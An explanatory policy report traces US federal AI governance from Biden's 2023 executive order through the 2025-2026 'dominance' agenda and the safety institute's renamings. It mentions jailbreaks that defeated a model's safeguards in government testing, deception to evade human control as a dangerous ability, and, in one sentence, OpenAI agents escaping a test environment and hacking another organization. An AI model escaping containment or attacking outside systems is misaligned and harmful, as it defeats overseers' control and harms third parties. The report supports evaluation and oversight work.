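# US federal AI policy after January 2025: the move from safety to dominance and the plans it affected

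## What US policy on advanced AI was, and what a transition plan is

Since January 2025 the United States government has withdrawn or rewritten most of its safety policy for advanced artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump set this direction in the first week of his second term with *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In 2026 the government brought back some testing of new models, on a voluntary basis. In this report, "dominance agenda" means the administration's AI policy as a whole.

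The change affected companies directly, and it also affected plans that researchers had published for reaching superintelligence without a catastrophe. Several of those plans depended on a federal government willing to regulate the companies that build AI. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task.

### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. This definition is awkward to write into law because it changes as the technology advances, so lawmakers have looked for something they can count. Training a model takes a vast number of arithmetic operations, which adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to the training data. "Compute" is the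 total number of those operations, and a compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

The usual American figure is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centers, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or roughly 10,000 chips running without pause for a year. Real chips never sustain their top speed, so an actual training run of this size would need more chips or more time.

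Counting the operations used to train a model has mostly practical advantages. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, a cloud provider can check it from outside, and it rises with the cost of the project, so small firms fall below the threshold. It is a less reliable measure of danger. More compute generally yields a more capable model, but engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as using five to twenty times the compute would. They conclude that a threshold should serve only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of what a model can do should then determine its developer's obligations.

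A fixed compute threshold meant for a few very large models will also cover many more over time unless someone raises it. In the records behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above 10^26 operations is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the Biden-era order that used that figure a month earlier, so no released model on Epoch's list crossed the threshold while the order stood, though the order's reporting duties also covered planned training runs. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports about 30 public models above that level in April 2025, against two above 10^26. Epoch AI projected around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

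US law now defines a frontier model in more than one way. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines it as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those the developer uses for later fine-tuning. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 uses hacking ability instead of compute, and applies to "covered frontier models" that pass a classified threshold. Anyone with the training records can check whether the California law covers a model, but only people with a security clearance can see the federal threshold.

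### Four ways for Washington to act

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and it needs no vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) explains that an order must rest on powers the Constitution or a statute gives the president, that it cannot spend money Congress has not appropriated, and that any later president can generally revoke it. In the report's example, George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors in 1992 to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's reversal in 2001, and Barack Obama undid that in 2009.

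An agency rule takes longer to make and to repeal. Congress gives an agency power over a subject, and the agency writes binding regulations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, the agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments (typically for at least 30 days), answer them, and wait another 30 days after publishing the final text. Repealing a rule requires the same steps. Bowers and Sheffner (2021), in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, add that an agency changing course must give good reasons and consider people who relied on the old rule, and a court can strike down the repeal if it does not. Congress can also overturn a rule. However, a new administration can withdraw a rule that has not yet appeared in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, without consulting anyone,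 and rules on military or foreign affairs can skip the comment stage.

A statute, or act of Congress, is the most durable of the four. A president cannot repeal or amend one alone, as FAS's *What Can President Trump "Undo"?* notes, drawing on advice to Congress. Undoing a statute takes a new act or a court ruling that it violates the Constitution. Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills mentioning artificial intelligence since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nearly half of those were passages in spending or defense bills.

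Finally, the government can ask companies for voluntary agreements. A company promises to do something, sometimes in return for access or technical help from an agency. Officials can conclude an agreement in weeks, but a company can abandon it just as fast, and an administration can lose interest in it. The June 2026 order relies on this method. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order's scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

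States also make law, but federal law can displace it. This is called preemption, and it follows from the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, distinguish express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly bars state rules on a subject, from implied preemption. Courts find implied preemption where federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state additions, where nobody could obey both laws, or where the state law obstructs a federal goal. In each case they ask what Congress intended. Businesses that sell nationally tend to favor preemption because it spares them rules that differ from state to state. Opponents answer that states can try out policies and that voters have more influence over a state legislature than over a federal agency.

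The doctrine had little effect on frontier AI because Congress had passed no law regulating the developers. States were free to regulate first. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test the largest models before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later.

### The position at the end of 2024

The federal AI policy that President Joe Biden left in place began on 21 July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight commitments, which the White House published as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also agreed to protect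 unreleased model weights (the parameters that make up a model) and to make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. The other four commitments were to mark AI-generated content, report what each system can and cannot do, research social harms such as bias, and work on problems like cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined the voluntary commitments on 12 September 2023. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls the commitments a "bridge to government action". Such action was needed because the published list contains no deadlines, named testers or penalties, so a company could satisfy it with very little testing.

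In October 2023, the White House issued *Executive Order 14110*, which, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. The Commerce Department set up a testing body, the AI Safety Institute, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The department also ran export controls that, from October 2022, aimed to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China.

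No federal law gave any agency broad authority over the development of AI, and this was still true in June 2026, according to Brooks Pierce's *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Biden policy relied almost entirely on the two weakest of the four instruments: an executive order that a successor could quickly revoke, and commitments that were not binding.

### Transition plans and what they need from Washington

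A transition plan is a published account of the steps by which the world could reach superintelligence, or avoid it, without catastrophe. This report uses "superintelligence" in its older sense, for the future technology that the plans treat as a danger. The government now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, including systems already on sale. According to the Commerce Department, President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the government's testing institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

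The plans fall into three families, which differ in the part they give to the federal government.

In the first kind of plan, private companies keep building AI and the federal government regulates them. A public authority examines frontier models, sets conditions for training or releasing them, and can refuse permission. This requires an agency with expert staff, the legal power to demand information and stop a release, and rules that survive an election. At the end of 2024 the government had a small number of such staff and received some of the information under the order, but nobody in the federal government had a general power to stop a release on safety grounds. Such plans depended on a statute that Congress had yet to write, or on an executive policy lasting long enough for Congress to pass one.

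Other plans would make the federal government the project leader. In a national project, the government leads, merges or owns the effort to build superintelligence. In a looser version, the democratic lead, companies stay in place, but the United States and its allies keep ahead of rivals and use that lead for safety work and bargaining. Both versions depend on public money or public direction, tight security around model weights, and control over who can buy advanced chips. They also depend on leaders being willing to give up some of their advantage for the sake of caution, which no law can guarantee. These plans have the most in common with the dominance agenda, at least on the surface, since both start from the wish to be ahead.

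The third family of plans seeks a halt, an enforced stop to building more capable AI or superintelligence, usually by law or treaty. A treaty would halt very little unless the US signed it and enforced it at home, because American firms own so much of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. US ratification requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, a higher bar than an ordinary statute faces. The treaty's members would also need some way of knowing where the large computing clusters are, which the Biden order had required companies to report.

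The families overlap. A regulator that refuses every license has imposed a halt, and a national project would still need rules for the companies outside it. But the events of 2025 and 2026, which came quickly, affected the families in different ways.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI |
| November 2023 | The Commerce Department announces the AI Safety Institute |
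| January 2025 | The Commerce Department issues the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide system of limits on chip exports |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 23 January 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which makes AI dominance national policy |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the diffusion rule |
| June 2025 | The institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
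| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts Senate Bill 53 on frontier developers |
| December 2025 | President Trump signs an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary government review of some models before release |
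| 4 June 2026 | House members circulate a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws |
| 29 September 2026 | President Trump orders the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence"; the institute takes its third name that autumn |

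## The Biden executive order on AI and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It fills 36 pages of the *Federal Register* and covers, among other subjects, civil rights, privacy, the effect of AI on workers and the government's own use of AI. Most of the text instructs federal agencies. Frontier developers' main duties came from section 4.2, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from them.

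### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that works in many contexts and performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also counted if it could easily be modified to do such tasks, even if it was released with safeguards against misuse. The order gave three examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets; and evading human control through deception. Many transition plans aim to prevent the loss of human control.

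Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs, including their defenses against theft and sabotage. They also had to state who owned and held the model weights and how they protected them. They had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and explain what they had done about those flaws. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to write guidance on such tests. Until it did, the reports had to include the results of any tests a company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report. Section 4.2 did not set a standard that models had to meet or let the department stop a training run or a release.

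Until the department could set better conditions, the order identified such models by a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

The order also required anyone who acquired, built or owned a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power. At full speed, such a cluster could complete a 10^26-operation run in about eleven and a half days. Building one would take roughly 320,000 of the A100 chips described earlier.

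Under a separate clause, the department was to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. The president based this clause on emergency economic powers and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

### The Defense Production Act and the proposed rule

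The reporting duty for American developers rested on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could direct private industry toward military needs. Presidents have since used it to speed up the Trans-Alaska pipeline and to get ventilators made during the COVID-19 pandemic. The act also lets the president demand reports and records from any person, partly to study whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has long used this power to survey defense industries. The bureau argued in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that makers of aircraft, signals-intelligence equipment and security software already build AI into their products, so the government needs to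 know who is developing the strongest models and how reliable and secure those models are.

This unusual use of the Act drew legal criticism. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argued that Congress meant the Act for producing and stockpiling tangible goods in a crisis, while the Biden order treated AI largely as a speculative future threat. Mehra also objected to President Trump's use of the Act to keep meat plants open during the pandemic. However, Mehra allowed that the president had "plausibly derived" the authority for the disclosure rules from the information clause. Trump revoked the Biden order before any court ruled on that point.

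On 26 January 2024, without waiting for a regulation, the department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. Three days later the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that the administration had used the Act to compel developers to report their safety test results.

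In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule to put these reports on a regular schedule. Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it had done a training run or acquired a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do so within six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to repair an incomplete answer and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. The proposal kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and left biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the minimum speed of the connecting network from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center.

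The public comments, due by 11 October 2024, were divided. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), submitted for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of compute thresholds. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended that the bureau widen the scheme, for example by letting company employees and outside parties file reports voluntarily.

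The bureau issued no final version of the proposed rule before President Biden left office. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reports that the Trump administration's spring 2025 regulatory agenda still listed the rule at the "Final Rule Stage". The entry was probably a leftover, since it lacks the asterisk that marks new items. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026), a summary of the agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, includes the rule neither among the pending items nor among the withdrawn ones. That summary covers only regulations affecting international trade, so the omission proves little. A proposed rule is not binding, and the order that had called for this one had been revoked.

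### The revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, a few hours into his second term. He used the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 of his predecessor's orders and memoranda and listed the AI order fifty-ninth. The opening paragraphs of Order 14148 attack diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but do not mention AI.

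Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, described the revocation as a campaign promise kept. Frazier also noted that President Trump did not, on that day, cancel an order President Biden had signed earlier that month on energy and data centers for AI, perhaps because Trump wanted the industry to grow.

Revoking an executive order ends the president's instructions to agencies but does not by itself withdraw the guidance, contracts and draft rules they produced under it. Executive Order 14179, signed on 23 January, three days after the revocation, addressed these. It also gave the reason the revocation had lacked, that existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation". The White House told three officials (the president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser) to review everything agencies had done under the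 Biden order and identify any action that was inconsistent with the goal of dominance or might present an obstacle to it. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. Where that took time, as with a formal regulation, they had to grant every available exemption until they finished.

The same officials had 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to give the president an action plan for achieving dominance. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

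Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy to foreign governments on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The first of these summits, held in Britain in 2023, had been called the AI Safety Summit, and Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about opportunity instead. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He promised that American AI would remain the world's standard and criticized European rules on online platforms and data protection. He also said that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, governments should consider whether the public or the company would benefit. Vance acknowledged that safety concerns would not disappear entirely, but he offered no American safety commitment to replace the order that President Trump had revoked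 three weeks before. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's joint declaration.

### Finished, lapsed and surviving work

By the Biden administration's own count, agencies had completed much of the order's work before it was revoked. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported on 26 July 2024 that agencies had met every 270-day deadline. The tasks due by then included NIST's guidance on generative AI and red-teaming, and the Energy Department's tools for checking whether a model could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Three months later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) put the total at "more than one hundred" actions, all on schedule. Many of these were documents, and a list of first-year results from the policy consultancy ML Strategies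 includes a global research agenda, a toolkit for schools and a framework for inclusive hiring. The documents remained after the revocation, but no agency had to keep using them, and the review ordered on 23 January allowed agencies to withdraw them.

The reporting requirement lapsed immediately, and the January orders did not replace it. The government lost its legal right to red-team results, the locations of the largest clusters and advance notice of large training runs. This was the most serious loss for the transition plans, because a licensing regulator and an enforced halt both depend on such information. The Biden order had only begun to supply this information, but no other federal program required companies to provide it.

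The legal authorities behind the order remained in place after its revocation. The information clause of the Defense Production Act is part of a statute, so a president could order a new survey of AI developers without new powers from Congress, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. The 2015 cyber emergency behind the cloud provisions also continued. President Trump's March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, which Congress printed as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), reported the revocation and said that the emergency "remains in effect".

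The October 2024 national security memorandum, which grew out of the AI order, was also not among the 78 Biden actions that Executive Order 14148 revoked. According to the Commerce Department, the memorandum put the AI Safety Institute at the center of government-wide testing of advanced models and directed it to work with the intelligence agencies. But Executive Order 14148 gave the national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. The institute continued under new names and with a changed mission.

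The guidance on agencies' own use of AI survived in altered form. Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025) recounts that the 2023 order directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write it. OMB issued one memorandum on using AI and another on buying it, and replaced both in April 2025. The new versions push agencies to adopt AI faster, but they keep the chief AI officers appointed under the old ones and still require tests and impact assessments for "high-impact" uses, those with serious consequences for people's rights or safety. The administration thus kept precautions for the government's own systems after it had stopped asking developers for reports.

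### Whether the order burdened innovation

The administration has treated the revocation as deregulation. *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings, describes it as one of the first steps against rules that the government thought were slowing the industry. But neither January order names a project that the Biden order delayed or a cost it imposed.

The better argument for this reading rests on what the order could have led to. It directed officials to work toward making safety guidelines at least partly mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure. The reporting duty would have applied to more companies as training runs grew, unless the department raised the threshold as the order instructed. The reports would also have put competing firms' trade secrets in one place, and the bureau called this information "extremely sensitive" when it asked for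 advice on storing it. Mehra worried most that a later president could use the precedent to stretch the Act further and regulate AI without Congress.

On the opposing reading, the order required little more than paperwork from frontier developers, and the bureau's own figures support this. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, all of them large technology firms, and that complying with the rule would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. If there were 15, each would have spent about 330 hours, or two months of one employee's time. Agencies have a reason to make such estimates low, but even ten times as much work would cost very little compared with a training run above the threshold. The figures also weaken the case for Vance's suspicion of established companies, at least for this rule, because the reporting duty fell only on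 large firms.

On the evidence, the order did not noticeably slow frontier development during its fifteen months. The claim that it would have done so later cannot be tested because the order was revoked. Supporters of the order must also accept that if the reporting duty placed almost no burden on companies, it restrained them very little. Its value then lay in what officials could learn from the reports and in the regulation they might have built on them.

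Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes President Trump's June 2026 order as stating that nothing in its testing scheme authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Biden order had not created such a requirement for frontier models either. It had required companies to report on their models, while the 2026 order asks them to submit some of those models for voluntary testing.

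## The AI Safety Institute and its two renamings

The AI Safety Institute outlived the executive order that prompted its creation. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 to help carry out the department's duties under Executive Order 14110, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has worked on measurement and technical standards for more than 120 years. NIST writes guidance and runs tests, but it does not license products or fine companies. The institute therefore started with scientific expertise but no power to compel developers, and this has not changed under any of its three names.

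### The first agreements and tests

The strategy that the institute published in May 2024 covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, also wanted to promote watermarking AI-generated content so that people can recognize it.

On 29 August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to the companies' new models and joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute would also work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The announcement does not mention any power to delay a release.

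The first model tested under these agreements was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American and British institutes examined it together and reported their methods in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They measured its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and tested how well its safeguards held up.

In the biology tests, the testers gave the model bioinformatics tools, programs that analyze data such as DNA sequences. With these tools, it matched and at times beat human experts. To test the safeguards, the American team used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, and had another language model grade the answers. The jailbreaks worked in most cases. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said that both sets of results revealed significant shortcomings.

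Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024. The public learned of its weak safeguards four weeks later, when the institutes published their technical report.

In December 2024 US AISI and UK AISI reported a second joint test, of OpenAI's o1. The version they received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the testers changed their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. The institutes warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests. In any such test, a low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that the testers had too little time to draw it out.

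### Survival and a new mandate

The institute barely survived the first months of the second Trump administration. In February 2025 advocates told Fortune (2025) that layoffs expected at NIST would badly damage federal work on AI safety. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reports that the institute narrowly escaped large cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team. The administration also left the institute out of the Paris summit where Vice President Vance spoke.

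As that headline indicates, officials first considered a name that kept the word "safety". An early draft of the press release also gave the institute largely the same duties as before. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out its mandate.

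| Subject | Before 3 June 2025 | After 3 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and spread good practice | Serve as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI |
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Testing | Voluntary agreements with developers, with access before and after release | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and unclassified tests for national security risks |
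| Foreign models | The 2024 agreements covered two American developers | Assess adversaries' models and their adoption, and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other governments | Joint tests and feedback with the British institute, and meetings with other countries' institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and secure US dominance of international standards |
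| Guidance | Guidelines and tests for AI safety | Guidelines for AI security, and help for industry in writing voluntary standards |
| Other agencies | Work with the intelligence agencies under the October 2024 memorandum | Develop and run tests with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |

The institute's testing work changed least. The institute kept its voluntary agreements, its place in NIST and its interest in weapons and hacking, but its mandate no longer included individual rights or watermarking.

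The phrase "demonstrable risks" matters more to the transition plans. The department did not define it, but it most naturally means risks that a tester can show in an existing system. A tester can measure whether a model writes a working cyberattack, but it is much harder to demonstrate in advance that a future model would escape its developer's control, the danger that many of the plans address. The Biden order had listed evasion of human control among its three examples of dangerous abilities, and the 2025 list leaves it out. Because "such as" introduces the 2025 list, the institute could still study that risk. Doing so became easier to justify in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another organization.

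In the statement, Secretary Lutnick said of the change, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." But the institute had not limited anyone, since its agreements were voluntary and its guidance was not binding.

Opposing foreign regulation was a new kind of duty for the institute. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* contrasts it with the Biden-era institute's talks with allies about fair conditions for companies operating globally. The duty also fits poorly with the institute's testing role, because the institute tests American models and now has to defend their makers against other countries' rules. A treaty to halt or limit AI would need technical inspectors whom several governments trusted, and this duty makes the institute a less likely candidate.

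### An evaluation after the change

After the renaming, the institute published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's in September 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that November. One of the most detailed is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it.

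The institute downloaded the model and ran it on its own rented servers instead of sending questions to Z.ai. To check that it had set the model up correctly, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It then compared GLM-5.2 with American models, whose outer layer of safeguards it had switched off so that refusals would not hide their abilities. The main scores, in percent, were these:

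| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported software faults) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
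| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 nearly equals the American models on science questions but falls far behind on hacking and on PortBench, the institute's own private test. A private test gives a better idea of real ability because developers cannot train on its questions. Z.ai had rated its model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the institute found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

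The institute combined the tests using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a model's ability from the difficulty of the tasks it solves. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed as well as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when the testers had it build working attacks step by step on ten ExploitBench tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The model is at least as easy to misuse as these results suggest, because anyone with the weights can remove its refusals.

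Joint work with Britain continued too. On 23 July 2026 the two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on another Chinese model. They tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

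### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as the institute's director, then removed Burns within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell 2026) quotes the department as saying only that it had decided to move in a different direction. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House had Burns removed, partly out of hostility to Anthropic.

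The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with Commerce's April statement, which named Fall as the next director and mentioned no time limit. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The department expected to announce a permanent head within weeks, but there was still none in early November.

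### The agreements of May and the restrictions of June

On 5 May 2026, between the two departures, the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate models before and after release, as the 2024 agreements had. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the department had also renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The institute now had agreements with five of the leading American developers.

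A few days later it deleted the announcement from its website. Officials told the CNN reporter Gold, in *'It feels like early COVID'*, that the White House had asked for the deletion because the notice would conflict with an executive order that President Trump planned to sign. The accounts do not report that any company withdrew.

The order the president signed on 2 June assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, but not the institute, to set a classified hacking threshold. About a week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the institute to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. The instruction came amid concern that people could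 use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Others in the administration objected that the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing. According to Gold, the White House also told the institute to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings with other agencies.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because attackers could use public reports on how well models build cyberattacks to choose a model. But the pause drew criticism from within the president's own party. In a letter printed in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the institute publish again. He argued that the institute's published findings help American researchers and had warned businesses about security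 flaws in DeepSeek's models.

The pause was not complete at first. The institute released its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in the second half of July, and the GLM-5.2 assessment included hacking scores for Mythos Preview. Evidently officials still allowed reports on Chinese models. The AI Action Plan had directed the institute to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, but the GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on this. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to explain that gap, the halted reports and the changes of director. By November the institute had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

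### The order of 29 September and the third name

*Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order of 29 September 2026, made "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the federal term for AI. The Commerce Department explains on its *Super Intelligence* page that the new term better captures the promise and "rapidly advancing capabilities" of these technologies. NIST retitled its main page on AI on 30 September. The order binds only the executive branch, so Congress, the courts and the states can keep the old term.

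The institute took its third name, CAISSI for short, but the list of its duties stayed almost word for word the same. NIST now includes "commercial SI systems" and "the state of international SI competition" among its concerns. The only other visible edit to the list replaces references to a named NIST laboratory with "NIST staff".

The June 2025 renaming came with a different mission, whereas this one changed little except vocabulary. The new terms make federal documents harder to read alongside the transition plans, since an official "SI evaluation" may concern an ordinary chatbot.

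### What ten million dollars buys

The Associated Press gives the institute's budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and reports that the British budget is almost six times as large. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. Gold reports that the institute has roughly 30 staff and its British counterpart about three times as many.

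Even with the loan, that comes to around $500,000 per employee, which has to cover salaries, rented chips and everything else. The GLM-5.2 assessment, released a month after the model, shows that a team of this size can assess one model at a time carefully. It cannot do the same for every model when it has agreements with five American developers and new Chinese models arrive every few weeks.

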